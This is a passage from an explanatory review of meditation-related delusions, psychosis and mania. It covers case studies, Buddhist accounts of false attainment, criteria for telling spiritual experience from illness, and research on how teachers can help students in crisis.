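Practitioners usually recovered without adopting a doctor's view of what had happened. Only seven regarded their experience as simply psychiatric. Fifteen had received psychiatric care or a diagnosis but still thought the experience was partly or wholly religious, and the remaining 11 had never considered a psychiatric explanation or had rejected it. A few held to a religious interpretation even after long and distressing episodes. Many changed their minds over time, often after talking to a teacher or psychiatrist. Wood, Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Intense Meditation-Related Experiences (IMREs) and Perceived Impacts on Self and Worldview*,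 likewise found that the meaning of an intense experience can change considerably as the meditator reflects on it.

### The young man's fourth retreat

The case of the 23-year-old on the Goenka course shows how a passing idea can become a conviction. His first three retreats had gone well, and he approached the fourth with "a lot more energy and determination".

He doubted the visions at first. After he stopped doubting them, he took the remark about a tree as a message to him. Soon he had a theory that explained everything around him, in which the whole retreat was a "set-up" and students became free by leaving it.

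One evening he acted on the theory by marching into the meditation hall, pointing at a teacher and declaring "I am!" He believed this was the code word that would show he had seen through the set-up. It is the first thing in his account that anyone else could have noticed, and by then he no longer doubted the theory.

The teacher suggested that he go to hospital, and an assistant drove him there but let him decide whether to go in. He thought this was another part of the set-up and refused. A belief of this kind is hard for other people to correct, because the believer interprets their attempts as part of the set-up. He went back to the retreat, and at the end the staff allowed him to drive other students home. His behaviour unnerved the students so much that they asked to get out of the car.

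At home, his terrified parents found him sitting cross-legged under a tree, as the Buddha had, and insisted that he get help. He saw therapists for several months and consulted meditation teachers, but took no medication. By then he thought the experience had been partly spiritual and partly delusional, but found nobody who would confirm either view. The ideas of reference faded over six months without specific treatment, so his recovery can't show what would have helped him sooner.

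### Three other courses

The second case began similarly but ended in a diagnosis. A 32-year-old woman from Eastern Europe, who had suffered sexual abuse but had no psychiatric history, went on a ten-day Tibetan Buddhist retreat. About five days in, she entered "a kind of trance" and had no thoughts for about three days. She became afraid that she would die, and she began to think that there was something special about her and that the teacher had something special to tell her.

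Unlike the young man, she told someone about her doubts, asking the main teacher whether she was going crazy. He told her to keep meditating on emptiness, the theme of the retreat. A second teacher said that progress should make her happy, not afraid. Her boyfriend, who was also there, suggested that she stop, but she carried on. On the way home, the traffic signs seemed to address her, and she thought her friends wanted to hurt her.

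Three days later she was in hospital, where she improved after two injections of a sedative and 16 hours of sleep. After three weeks she felt a "special need" to restart the experience and meditated again. The paranoia returned within about three days, and she came to believe that the people around her were demons. A doctor treated her with an antipsychotic, and she was diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

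In the third case, the man's illness began before most of his meditation. He had bipolar disorder and stopped taking his lithium about a year after he took up Zen. He practised intensely and had repeated periods of mania, during which he believed that his teacher had chosen him as successor. One day he roared like a lion at a nun who prompted him to get up for walking meditation. The monks sent him away and told him to return only with a psychiatrist's note, and he had no contact with the centre for 25 years. He now calls his belief about succeeding his teacher a manic delusion. He is less sure about the changes in his sense of self at the time, which seemed to him more like *satori*, the Zen term for awakening.

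The fourth man never saw a psychiatrist and has built a career on his experience. He began to feel an energy that moved his body into yoga postures, and over many years he came to treat it as a guide that heals and teaches other people through him. Once he felt it lift him out of the bath and walk him to a second-floor balcony. He had already raised one leg when he thought that the energy wanted to fly and didn't know he couldn't. He pulled back, trembling, and concluded, "I can't always trust this energy." He kept his belief in the energy but was critical enough of it to save his life. He says his years with the energy brought him peace and made him the teacher he is.

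### Did an earlier illness make the beliefs more likely?

The practitioners with delusion-like beliefs were about as likely as those without them to have a psychiatric history (10 of 33, compared with 10 of 35) or earlier trauma (11 of 33, compared with 10 of 35). The researchers conclude that existing mental illness can't be the whole explanation. The result is surprising because psychological distress and a tendency to odd perceptions were among the best predictors of adverse effects in the survey of 886 American meditators.

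The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The groups were so small that the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if a psychiatric history was about twice as common in one group as in the other. More importantly, the study selected people who had difficulties. If a psychiatric history makes all kinds of difficulty more likely, it will be common in both groups, and comparing them won't show its effect.

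The project's exclusions also left only three practitioners with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia in the sample. Because nobody asked systematically about delusional beliefs, some of the 35 may have had them without saying so, which would make the groups look more alike than they were.

Twenty-three of the 33 had no history of mental illness, which suggests that a teacher can't rely on asking about it. The exclusions make that share larger than it would be among meditators in general, and the result gives little reason to think that such a history is harmless.

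People with delusion-like beliefs were less likely to be meditation teachers, but more of them had practised regularly for over ten years before their difficulties began (14 of 33, compared with 7 of 34). Long practice evidently doesn't protect everyone, so it is hard to argue that skill protects teachers from such beliefs. Perhaps people who have had these beliefs seldom become teachers, or teachers prefer not to admit to them. The difference in years of practice was only just statistically significant, and the team compared about a dozen characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

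A person's reasons for meditating may matter too. In *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences*, people who meditated for spiritual reasons were more likely to report psychotic-like experiences than those who meditated for their health. But people who already have unusual experiences might well turn to meditation to explore them.

### Case reports of psychosis and mania

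Psychiatrists' case reports describe more serious illness than most of the VCE interviews, since a meditator usually has to reach a clinic or hospital before anyone writes a report. The earliest well-known report, Walsh and Roche's *Precipitation of acute psychotic episodes by intensive meditation* (1979), describes three people in their twenties who became psychotic on retreats. All three had been in hospital for schizophrenia before. One, a 25-year-old man, had stopped his medication, fasted from the third day and cut his sleep to an hour or two a night. Another, a woman who accused people of stealing her possessions, could still describe her breakdown with remarkable detachment.

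Walsh and Roche had observed several thousand people in intensive training and knew of only these three episodes. They concluded that the danger seemed limited to people with a history of schizophrenia.

Later reports make that conclusion hard to sustain. *Meditation as a Therapy or a Threat* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) describes seven patients from India, only one of whom had a psychiatric history. *Meditation-induced psychosis* (Sharma, Mahapatra and Gupta, 2019) collects 28 published cases, including 14 of acute psychosis, seven of schizophrenia and three of mania with psychotic symptoms. Only half of the 28 case reports mentioned a precipitating factor, such as lost sleep, lack of food, drugs, stress or earlier mental illness, but case reports often omit details, so some of the other patients may have had such factors too.

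One of Singh's patients was a 26-year-old student whose mania looks much like some chatbot cases. She had been going to a meditation centre for four months and had begun meditating for hours at any time of day and sleeping little. She talked constantly about the centre's view of the world, started conversations with strangers, and felt that she was special and could do anything through the "vibes" from meditation. She recovered within a week of taking lithium and giving up meditation, so it is unclear which helped. Another patient, a 43-year-old shopkeeper with one previous manic episode, became manic after a ten-day course with 11 hours of meditation a day, although he had kept taking his medication.

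The belief that one's death will save others also recurs, and it can be extremely dangerous. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman in London who became psychotic three days into a week-long retreat. She saw faces turn demonic and believed that her family was in grave danger and that only her death could save them. She had had one drug-induced psychosis six years earlier, but this time a drug test was negative. Her symptoms cleared within six days on a low-dose antipsychotic.

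Not everyone recovers so quickly. Popular Science's *Meditation isn’t always calming* describes a viola student who came back from a mass meditation in India believing she had absorbed her guru's power. She went out in freezing weather without a coat because she thought she was immune to cold. Fourteen years later, she was doing well on medication for schizoaffective disorder, a condition related to schizophrenia, but she still saw messages in objects.

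### Can the reports show that meditation was the cause?

The best evidence that meditation can set off psychosis comes from people who fell ill again when they returned to it. Joshi, Manandhar and Sharma (2021), in *Meditation-Induced Psychosis*, describe a man from Nepal who became psychotic after ten days of intensive Vipassana and recovered within a month. He stayed well without medication for nine years, then went on a 20-day retreat because he thought meditation could no longer harm him. On the sixteenth day he began to say that people were watching him and wanted to hurt him, and at home he accused his wife of poisoning his food. His delusions were about persecution and, in the first episode, also about messages meant for him. He showed no sign of grandiosity. Yorston (2001) reports a patient who had two manic episodes, one after yoga and one after Zen.

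The man was healthy for nine years between his two episodes, which makes coincidence less plausible, but meditation wasn't the only possible cause. On his second retreat he also slept four or five hours a night, ate once a day and spoke to no one. Joshi and colleagues rate the link as only "possible" on the standard scoring system for drug side effects. The Eastern European woman's relapse is even weaker evidence, because she resumed meditating just three weeks after her first psychosis and might have relapsed anyway.

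Pawan Sharma, a psychiatrist in Nepal who co-wrote the 2019 review, told Popular Science that a sudden and uncharacteristic interest in meditation may itself be a symptom of the illness. This could apply to Singh's student, whose hours of meditation grew along with her mania. The series included her case because she had meditated intensively before falling ill, so it can't show how often the same illness appears in people who don't meditate.

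For several patients, it is less likely that the illness was about to appear anyway. Two of Singh's patients had their first episode at 38 and 44, well past the usual age. In a personal account, Damcho Pamo, a British woman with no earlier psychological problems, describes becoming psychotic and manic at 51 on an intensive Zen retreat.

The 2025 study compares such episodes with "Jerusalem syndrome", in which visitors to the city develop religious delusions. Some were already ill and travelled there because of their beliefs. Others had no history of mental illness, developed delusions over several days in the city and recovered within a few more. The researchers suggest that an encounter with something deeply meaningful can be a stressor, and that a retreat may be one too.

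They also treat delusion-like beliefs as partly an "idiom of distress", meaning suffering expressed in the language of the surrounding culture. Sharma relies less on culture to explain these beliefs. "Delusion is delusion", he said in an interview that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle quotes, and he attributes psychosis in meditators to brain chemistry. Both explanations can apply to the same person. A man can think he is the Buddha because he has spent a week hearing about the Buddha, and be unable to doubt it because something has gone wrong in his brain.

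### Buddhist warnings about false attainment

Buddhist writers described many of these beliefs long before psychiatrists did. According to Tricycle, *Meditation Sickness*, a 2026 collection of sources edited by the historian C. Pierce Salguero, includes scriptures that list spiritual pride and false beliefs about enlightenment alongside complaints such as joint pain and itchy palms.

The *Śūraṅgama Sūtra* gives the most detailed account of false attainment, describing fifty deceptive states. In one, a meditator has a sublime vision, feels tremendous courage and resolves to equal all the Buddhas. In the translation from the City of Ten Thousand Buddhas, a monastery in California, this "does not indicate sagehood". If the meditator understands this, there is no error and the state passes in time, but if he considers himself a sage, "a demon of insanity will enter his mind". In another state,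 a meditator finds that he can leave his body. In the version on the website Lotus Underground, there is nothing unwholesome in this "unless he thinks that he is now a sage".

Leaving the demons aside, the sutra distinguishes between an experience and its appraisal, as the VCE team does. In the sutra, the vision is harmless, and the danger is in what the meditator concludes about himself. The sutra also attributes the state to being "too anxious to excel in cultivation", which fits the young man's extra determination on his fourth retreat.

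In Tibetan Buddhism, the word *nyams* refers to temporary experiences that come with meditation practice, some of which closely resemble ideas of reference and paranoia. The nineteenth-century teacher Düdjom Lingpa described meditators who take everything they see and hear as an omen, even the chirping of birds, and others who are convinced that everyone is gossiping about them.

The Burmese Theravāda teacher Mahāsi Sayādaw, in *Buddhist Meditation and its Forty Subjects*, lists ten "corruptions of insight", including brilliant lights, rapture, great energy and a feeling that mindfulness continues without effort. They leave the student so elated that he can no longer keep silent. His *The Progress of Insight* places them just before the stage at which a meditator learns to distinguish the path from what is not the path. High mood, energy and talkativeness are also signs of mania, so a teacher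 who knows only the traditional list could mistake mania for a stage of meditation.

Buddhist concepts can make a delusional belief seem normal as well as expose it. Ten of the 33 experts in the VCE project had seen delusion-like beliefs in students or clients, and most of them were concerned. But three regarded some such beliefs as normal, including one who linked a student's belief in being enlightened or having special powers to the corruptions of insight. The Japanese writer Kurata Hyakuzō, whose memoir is in Salguero's collection, interpreted his insomnia, confusion and obsessive thoughts as blessings on the way to enlightenment.

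An experience may also fit a traditional category and still be harmful. Tibetan texts describe meetings with an inner teacher and can present them as genuine signs of attainment, so the woman who felt that a teacher had entered her had a traditional explanation for her experience. But she was becoming increasingly unstable, and she and her human teacher decided that the inner teacher's guidance was invalid and possibly dangerous.

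The sutra's advice to recognise the state and remain unconfused helps only a meditator who can still do so, and the young man soon could not. *The Seven Stages of Purification*, a Theravāda guide, says the corruptions arise just when all the meditator's doubts about body and mind "vanish together in an instant". A student in that condition is unlikely to ask whether anything is wrong, and on a silent retreat the teacher may be the only person able to notice.

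## How do meditation teachers decide that a student needs help?

Psychiatrists and scholars of religion have usually approached this decision by asking whether an experience is religious or a symptom of illness. A mistake either way can do harm. *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology* (Jackson and Fulford, 1997) compares giving antipsychotic drugs for a spiritual experience to treating political dissidents as though they were ill. Since the 1980s, clinicians have proposed several ways to distinguish spiritual experiences from illness, but all are hard to apply.

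### Spiritual emergency

In the 1980s, the psychiatrist Stanislav Grof and his wife Christina argued that many people in strange and frightening mental states were going through a difficult stage of growth rather than suffering from an illness. They called such a crisis a "spiritual emergency", a play on "emergence". According to the Center for the Study of World Religions' *Rainbow Spiralling Vortex* (2026), Christina Grof's own periods of suffering, isolation and confusion led her to set up the Spiritual Emergency Network in 1980 at the Esalen Institute, a centre for alternative therapies in California.

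*Spiritual Emergency* (Grof and Grof, 2017), a reprint of a 1986 article, counts a crisis as a spiritual emergency only if it meets certain conditions. A medical and psychiatric examination must first rule out causes such as a brain tumour. The person must then be able to see the crisis as happening in their own mind, and to cooperate with a helper. This excludes people with severe paranoia, and it would have excluded the young man who believed that his whole retreat was a set-up.

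But the Grofs admit that in some cases a spiritual emergency can't be clearly distinguished from psychosis. The helper may then have to try the Grofs' approach and see how the person responds. If the person turns out to be psychotic, this delays treatment that might have improved the long-term course of the illness.

Questionnaires haven't cleanly separated psychosis from spiritual emergency either. Goretzki (2008), in *The differentiation of psychosis and spiritual emergency*, surveyed 109 members of the public and found that people who had had a psychotic episode also scored higher for spiritual emergency. She left open whether psychosis is just spiritual emergency, or the other way round. *Spontaneous Spiritual Awakenings* lists some differences that later studies found, in depression, anxiety, stress and alogia (unusually sparse speech). But a teacher can't tell from a difference in average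 scores which of the two a particular student has.

The network's work led to a proposal to the American Psychiatric Association, which in 1994 added "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to its diagnostic manual, the DSM, as something that may need a clinician's attention but is not a mental disorder. *Religious or spiritual problem* (Lukoff, 1998) describes a religious problem as a conflict over an institution's beliefs or practices, and a spiritual problem as distress about one's relationship with a higher power. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) describes the category's recent extension to moral problems.

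The manual's category gives clinicians a name for a problem once they have decided that it isn't an illness, but it doesn't help them much in deciding. Lindahl and colleagues add that the manual mainly describes losing or questioning one's faith, so the category doesn't fit someone who has visions particularly well.

### The checklists

Jackson and Fulford compared five people who had had spiritual experiences with five who were recovering from psychosis and interpreted it in religious terms. The two groups' experiences were too alike to tell apart by form or content. They argued that the distinction depended on how an experience fitted into the person's values and beliefs, and on whether it strengthened or severely impaired their ability to act.

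They illustrated the argument with three detailed cases. In *Commentary on “Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology”*, Lu, Lukoff and Turner point out that all three turned out well. A teacher, however, has to decide whether a student needs help before knowing the outcome. In a 2002 article also called *Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology*, Brett accepts two further objections from other critics, that experiences major religions accept as spiritual can be distressing or disabling, and that an experience can invigorate someone without being spiritual. Brett thinks that improved functioning may still count as evidence, but only over the longer term. A shorter test could mistake mania for improvement, because a manic person can be extremely active and feel better than ever.

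In *Commentary on “Spiritual Experience and Psychopathology”*, the psychiatrist Roland Littlewood saw no reason why any case had to be either spiritual or pathological, except to satisfy doctors and clergy who wanted clarity and order.

The best-known checklist comes from two Brazilian researchers, Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida. For *Differential diagnosis between spiritual experiences and mental disorders of religious content* (2009), they reviewed 135 articles and identified the nine features that researchers most often associated with a healthy spiritual experience. Such an experience causes no suffering, doesn't disrupt work or relationships, and is brief and occasional. The person keeps a critical attitude, stays in control of the experience, and has no other mental disorder. The experience also fits the person's culture or religion, leads to personal growth over time, and is directed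 towards others.

Menezes Júnior and Moreira-Almeida give exceptions to several of these features. For example, the early stages of a religious experience can involve great suffering, and trained mediums can sustain their experiences for a long time without harm. They advise using the features as a set, but don't specify how many a person must have or which matter most.

Grandiose beliefs are a particular problem for this list. A man who is elated because he believes he must save mankind isn't suffering, and his mission is directed towards others.

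Menezes Júnior (2012), in *Estudo prospectivo sobre o diagnóstico diferencial entre experiências mediúnicas e transtornos mentais*, later tested the features by following 115 people for a year. They had had unusual experiences and had sought help at centres of Spiritism, a religion in which mediums communicate with the dead. The features were associated with better psychological and social quality of life at the start and a year later. This is modest support, because features such as the absence of suffering are almost part of what quality of life means. Also, 93% of the participants had a mental disorder, mostly anxiety or depression, so the study had very few healthy people for comparison.

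### Does this person need support?

Lindahl and colleagues also objected that several scholars had based their picture of psychosis on research on patients, but their picture of mysticism on religious texts and old theories, some of which counted only pleasant experiences as mystical. In *Progress or Pathology?*, the team instead analysed what the VCE project's practitioners and experts had said about real decisions. The interviewers had no standard question about these decisions, but the subject came up in all but three interviews.

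Many of these people were trying to decide whether the student needed help, not whether the experience was religious or pathological. Lindahl and colleagues defined an intervention as anything other than continuing the same meditation, from a change of technique to a hospital stay. A teacher who takes this approach can believe that a student's terror is a genuine stage of insight and still take the student off the retreat. One teacher thought a woman's student was psychotic, while a nun blamed "spirit harm". The teacher replied that the nun could label it whatever she wanted.

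Some psychiatrists also treat diagnosis and spiritual meaning as separate questions. *Spiritually significant hallucinations* recommends considering both in every case, and warns against working through a checklist without listening to the patient. It recommends asking relatives or a spiritual leader, with the patient's consent, whether the patient's beliefs have recently changed quickly.

Lindahl and colleagues started with the nine Brazilian features, merged two of them, and added three criteria that emerged from the interviews, for a total of eleven.

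| Criterion | What people considered | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenological qualities | What the experience itself was like | One practitioner had surges of bliss and saw lights. The teacher said not to worry about them. |
| Distress | Whether the person could bear it | A teacher distinguished feeling terror and staying seated from having to run out of the room. |
| Control | Whether the person could change or stop it | "I can't get out of this," said a lifelong meditator who had always been able to before. |
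| Duration | How long it lasted or how often it returned | One practitioner grew scared when sounds stayed very loud and colours very bright for days. |
| Impact | Whether it did good or harm afterwards | Two psychologists told a practitioner that they had never seen anyone change so much, and that it was wonderful. |
| Functional impairment | Whether the person could still manage daily life | One practitioner saw a traffic light change and had to remember what the colour meant. |
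| Health history | Past or present illness or trauma | Teachers suggested an earlier trauma to a practitioner who couldn't think of one. |
| Critical attitude | Whether the person could doubt it | One man could no longer tell whether he was dreaming and went to his teacher for help. |
| Circumstances of onset | When and where it began | A teacher saw nearly everything that came up on a retreat as "part of retreat". |
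| Cultural compatibility | Whether it fitted the beliefs of the person or group | One practitioner put her trouble down to *kuṇḍalinī*, a spiritual energy. Her retreat centre didn't believe in such releases. |
| Teacher's skills or resources | Whether the teacher could handle it | After 30 years at a monastery, a teacher realised that a student's case was far beyond her expertise. |

### Signs that usually led to help

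Teachers and practitioners always treated suicidal thoughts as a problem, even brief ones. Teachers often intervened when they saw signs of mania or psychosis, such as lost sleep and appetite, an exaggerated good mood, delusions and paranoia. One Theravāda teacher stepped in when a student who was neither eating nor sleeping got "wound up in an ecstatic way". This student may well have felt wonderful, so a teacher who waited for distress could have failed to notice that the student needed help.

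People considered whether a student had a critical attitude towards their experiences almost only when the student had visions, strange beliefs, disorganised thinking or disruptive behaviour. If a student sounded out of touch with reality, one teacher would ask them to explain more, to find out whether the belief was only "a little weird" or the start of something worse. A clinician who also taught meditation wanted to know whether students believed that their visions or the voices they heard were real.

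One woman couldn't tell whether she was in her own body or in her reflection in the mirror, and feared she had gone crazy. Her husband found her fear reassuring, because someone who was really crazy would have "inhabited that state". Partial doubt is harder to judge. Another practitioner knew that an experience was crazy but was also "kind of believing it", and found this mixture the most unsettling part.

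One practitioner thought that people in a spiritual crisis could describe their strange experiences precisely, whereas mentally unbalanced people could not. This test isn't safe to rely on, because one of Walsh and Roche's patients with schizophrenia could also give precise descriptions.

Impaired functioning often alerted other people to a problem. Two practitioners were hospitalized after they stopped communicating, and another after hitting seven parked cars because distances looked wrong. Even turning sideways during a meditation session could suggest a problem. But communities differed in how much unusual behavior they tolerated. Monks sent away a Zen student who roared like a lion at a nun. On another retreat, a practitioner in a trance yelled when interrupted. Staff led the practitioner out of the hall, two people stayed to help the practitioner become more grounded, and the retreat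 continued.

A change for the worse was another common reason to intervene. One man's distorted sense of his own body grew so much worse overnight that he hardly slept. Teachers also worried when a problem spread from meditation to other parts of a student's life.

### When distress is part of the path

Distress is a less reliable sign, because Buddhist teaching leads some students to expect it. Theravāda Buddhism describes a stage of insight called the "knowledge of appearance as terror", a fear that comes from perceiving that nothing is permanent. Teachers who knew this stage didn't want to treat every frightened student as ill, but they also didn't want to call the fear normal "if the wheels are starting to fall off", as one of them put it.

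The teachers therefore combined distress with other criteria. One thought that students could usually work through overwhelming experiences in their practice, but that a student who stayed overwhelmed "for days on end" should leave the retreat. Another became concerned when fear continued even after the student stopped meditating. In both cases the distress might have been expected, and its persistence was the reason to act.

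How long an experience can last before teachers worry depends on what it is. They might expect insomnia at first but became concerned after a few days, whereas a lasting change in the sense of self can be the goal of practice. Even teachers within Theravāda disagreed about how long the difficult stages of insight should last. One, who taught in a monastery, said that no stage should last more than a day. Another thought that the stages together could last for months or years.

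Loss of control was also ambiguous. One teacher described a normal stage in which "the practice really takes over", which can be very unsettling. Another compared some students to a hot-air balloon that has come loose with nobody on board who knows how to operate it. Several practitioners who had surges of energy they couldn't direct were advised to stop meditating.

Some people also used distress to judge what kind of experience someone had had. One teacher told a student that an experience had not been enlightenment because the student was "suffering too much". The teacher may have been right, but a student who was blissfully and wrongly certain of being enlightened would pass the same test.

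### Later benefit and health history

Lindahl and colleagues single out two criteria as misleading. The first is later benefit, which is part of impact. Some Western Buddhists borrow the Christian term "dark night" for the hard stages of meditation, and one teacher said it differs from depression because only a dark night ends in equanimity. This distinction may be reasonable in retrospect, but it gives no guidance about a student who is miserable now.

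Expecting a benefit can also lead teachers to recommend more meditation when the student needs something else. A Tibetan Buddhist practitioner had such severe flashbacks of childhood sexual abuse that she struggled to practise. Another practitioner told her that the flashbacks were "just part of the purification". Someone who believes that pain is a sign of impurities leaving can mistake worsening pain for progress. A third practitioner resisted a psychiatric diagnosis for years, thinking that the answer was more practice.

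The second misleading criterion is health history. Some teachers attributed every difficulty to it. One had never known meditation to cause a new difficulty: "It's always someone who has that pre-existing difficulty." This reasoning easily becomes circular, because if every strange experience in someone with a psychiatric history counts as illness, none can count as a genuine religious experience.

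The team notes that only 32% of the practitioners reported a psychiatric history and 43% a history of trauma. Given the project's exclusions, these figures are weaker evidence against the teachers' view than they seem. Other teachers took a more moderate view. One said that people who had been manic before seemed "extremely prone" to another episode during or soon after a course, but this teacher had also seen people become manic for the first time on a course.

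Both criteria are convenient for teachers. They can credit the practice when a crisis ends well and blame the student's past when it doesn't.

### The teacher's own position

Teachers in different traditions can respond differently to the same vision. One Theravāda teacher called visions and hallucinations "a *big* red flag", except for the lights that concentration practice is supposed to produce. When a Zen student reported a hallucination, her teacher called it *makyō*, a "devil's dream", and told her it was encouraging but that she should let it go. Both teachers wanted students to lose interest in visions, but only the first would have suspected that something was wrong.

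Few people thought the circumstances in which a problem began were enough to decide whether a student needed help. Some assumed that problems that began in meditation were part of it and that more meditation would resolve them. A clinician who taught meditation disagreed, because a retreat can trigger a psychotic episode without the episode being spiritual.

Teachers' confidence in their own judgment varied too. Those with clinical training were more likely to watch for physical signs, such as restlessness, changes in breathing and trouble keeping eye contact. Many without it said serious psychological problems were outside their expertise. Several said they needed to know a student well, and one clinician who taught meditation doubted being able to tell the difference in an emergency room. Teachers on a ten-day course seldom know their students that well. Even teachers who do know a student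 may not act promptly. One man had "manic" symptoms for several months before his teachers decided they had lost control of the situation and took him to hospital.

A teacher or retreat centre may also have an interest in describing a student's difficulties as progress, or in blaming the student for them. Lindahl and colleagues therefore want the student's values and goals to count in the decision. They accept that this is difficult when a student is manic or deluded and may be unable to judge their own interests. In such cases they suggest also considering the student's relationships inside and outside the meditation community.

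### How good are these judgments?

The study can show which signs teachers used, but not how often the teachers were right, because nobody recorded a teacher's judgment at the time and then checked what became of the student. Lindahl and colleagues call for studies that would do this and establish which criteria should override others.

Suicidal thoughts are reason enough to get a student help before such a study is done. The missing information matters more for the other signs, because a teacher who acts on them too readily could end a retreat that was doing the student good. For example, teachers expect some sleeplessness during intensive practice, and these interviews can't show how many sleepless students recover after a few nights and how many become manic.

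## What helps a meditator in trouble, and what makes things worse?

Teachers have little tested guidance on how to help a student in a meditation crisis, and no controlled trial has studied the question. Cheetah House's *Scientific Articles*, a reading list on the risks of meditation, includes 60 papers published between 2020 and late 2025. Judging by their titles, none tests a treatment for people already in crisis. Most of the advice comes from later interviews with meditators, teachers and clinicians, especially those in the VCE project.

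In the project's main paper, Lindahl and colleagues counted how many people named each factor as having influenced their difficulties or their students'.

| Factor | Practitioners who mentioned it | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the teacher | 97% | 97% |
| Amount, intensity or consistency of practice | 93% | 94% |
| Psychotherapy or medical treatment | 68% | 79% |
| Diet | 46% | 24% |
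| Medication | 40% | 58% |
| Grounding | 38% | 55% |
| Sleep | 38% | 18% |
| Exercise | 33% | 21% |

A student counts towards the 97% whether the teacher helped or made everything worse, so these figures are not success rates. Practitioners also described many of the remedies they tried as useless or harmful, and what helped one person sometimes harmed another.

### Immediate danger

A teacher first has to find out whether the student might die or hurt someone. In the main VCE sample, 17% of practitioners reported suicidality. *Challenging and Adverse Meditation Experiences* (Lindahl, Britton and colleagues, 2019) reports that most teachers thought suicidal thoughts called for psychotherapy and not for meditation alone. One teacher thought that brief suicidal thoughts could arise in the difficult stages of insight and that students could deal with them through practice. Relying on practice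 in this way is dangerous, because nobody knows in advance which suicidal thoughts will be brief.

Asking about suicide may not be enough if the student has grandiose beliefs. A teacher should also ask what the student feels called upon to do. The man who nearly climbed over his balcony didn't want to die. He felt he was following an energy that wanted to fly. The young man on his fourth retreat thought he might have to sacrifice himself to save mankind.

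The young man's teacher was right to suggest a hospital, but the assistant who drove him there left him to decide whether to go in. Respecting a student's choice is usually good practice, but this student believed the trip was part of a set-up, so he wasn't really deciding about medical care. The assistant probably couldn't have forced him, but could have gone in with him, asked the hospital staff to come out, or phoned his parents. The retreat staff later let him drive other students home, though they didn't need psychiatric training to see that this was risky.

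### Less meditation, or none

If intensive practice is helping to cause the trouble, less of it should bring relief. In the main VCE sample, 60% of practitioners said their difficulties eased when they cut down, and 61% said the difficulties came back when they resumed. In *a place to land*, a November 2025 Tricycle interview, Willoughby Britton calls this pattern a classic sign that meditation is the cause. The pattern is weaker evidence that cutting down is a cure, because people tend to cut down when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. Those who leave a retreat also get back their normal sleep and company.

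The frightened woman's teacher on the Tibetan Buddhist retreat told her to keep meditating rather than stop. After she left hospital, she started again on her own and soon relapsed. Advice to stop therefore has to cover a period after the student feels better, though nobody has established how long. The Zen student with bipolar disorder took up a gentler practice after long periods without meditating, and reported no ill effects.

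Some people can continue meditating if they have other help. Lindahl and colleagues' 2019 chapter describes two women from an earlier study. One began to have images of childhood sexual abuse during a three-month retreat, so she stopped meditating and saw a psychiatrist. The other kept meditating while in psychotherapy and on medication.

A teacher can also change the technique. Britton cites an experiment in which people tried focusing on the breath, a mantra or a simple mental image, then chose the one they liked best. Their heart rates were lower with their preferred focus, and they showed signs of stress with the others. But the sessions lasted only ten minutes, so the result is of little use for a student on the eighth day of a retreat who can no longer doubt his visions. Stopping meditation is the more cautious choice for him.

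Some clinicians use meditation to treat psychosis. *I was trying to save the world* cites reviews of mindfulness programmes for people with psychosis, which found improvements in functioning and smaller improvements in delusions and hallucinations. These programmes limit meditation to about ten minutes and don't require it as homework, so their results aren't evidence for continuing a retreat. Fewer than half of the trials actively checked for adverse effects.

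### Sleep, food, company and grounding

Many interviewees thought that restoring sleep, regular meals and exercise had helped. Two clinicians quoted in the 2019 chapter argued that lost sleep, not meditation, was the real cause of psychosis in meditators. But meditation can itself reduce sleep, so the two causes are hard to separate. In an early trial, Britton recorded sleepers' brainwaves, breathing and eye movements, and found that meditation led to more awakenings and less deep sleep. A meditation teacher told her that everyone knew this. A student may therefore be unable to catch up on sleep while keeping to a retreat's schedule.

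The woman from the Tibetan retreat improved in hospital after a long sleep, but she had also received a sedative, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

Grounding means using ordinary physical and social activity to bring attention back to the body and surroundings. The Theravāda teacher recommended it for the ecstatic student who wasn't sleeping. The reasoning is that silence, stillness and isolation can distort perception and thinking, so the student needs more ordinary contact with the world. A walk or a meal with other people would provide that contact, but further exercises in observing sensations might not, even though they also direct attention to the body. The woman who recalled abuse had been following her teacher's advice to focus on the pressure in her head and back.

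Of the 33 practitioners with delusion-like beliefs, only five mentioned using grounding activities, six changed their diet and three did yoga. Nobody has tested whether any of this shortens an episode. Rest, food and company are worth offering even without a trial because they are easy to provide and rarely do harm, as long as they don't delay medical care for someone who is manic or in danger.

### How the teacher responds

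*The Teacher Matters* (Canby et al., 2025) uses the VCE interviews to examine how teachers affected students' recovery. According to Britton, the paper's senior author, meditators rated teachers as both the most helpful and the most harmful influence.

Helpful teachers were warm, empathetic and available. Unhelpful ones were hard to reach, didn't check on their students, or knew little about meditation-related difficulties. Harmful ones dismissed the problem, blamed the student or gave stock answers such as "keep sitting" and "just observe". In comments published by Mindfulness Exercises, a website for meditation teachers, Britton gives "the only way out is through" as another example. She says no phrase is always bad, but such phrases can feel dismissive and may do harm.

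The frightened woman's main teacher gave her this kind of answer. The second teacher at least recognised that something was wrong, but neither teacher had her stop the practice.

Students gave these ratings themselves, often years later, and those who were still suffering may have judged their teachers more harshly. A student who is certain of being enlightened may also see a teacher who agrees as warm and supportive, and a teacher who has doubts as dismissive. The findings are a good reason for teachers to be kind and attentive, but they can't show that agreeing with a student's belief helps.

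Britton also describes a study in which students' relationships with teachers and fellow meditators predicted both improvement and deterioration in their mental health better than the type or amount of meditation did. However, a student who is getting worse may fall out with people as a result, so the relationships may not have been the cause.

Blaming students for their problems can also keep a teacher from learning how they are doing, because it gives them a reason to keep quiet about later problems. Lindahl and colleagues report that Theravāda teachers attributed problems to too much concentration and too little mindfulness, Zen teachers to posture and breathing, and Tibetan teachers to misuse of advanced practices. All of these explanations treat the problem as the student's mistake.

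### Calling it "progress" or "illness"

A frightened student often wants to know what is happening, and the answer affects what the student does next. Hearing that other meditators have had the same experience can be a great relief. Some practitioners in the VCE study said that accepting an experience made it less distressing, but others said that acceptance had only prolonged their symptoms when they needed help.

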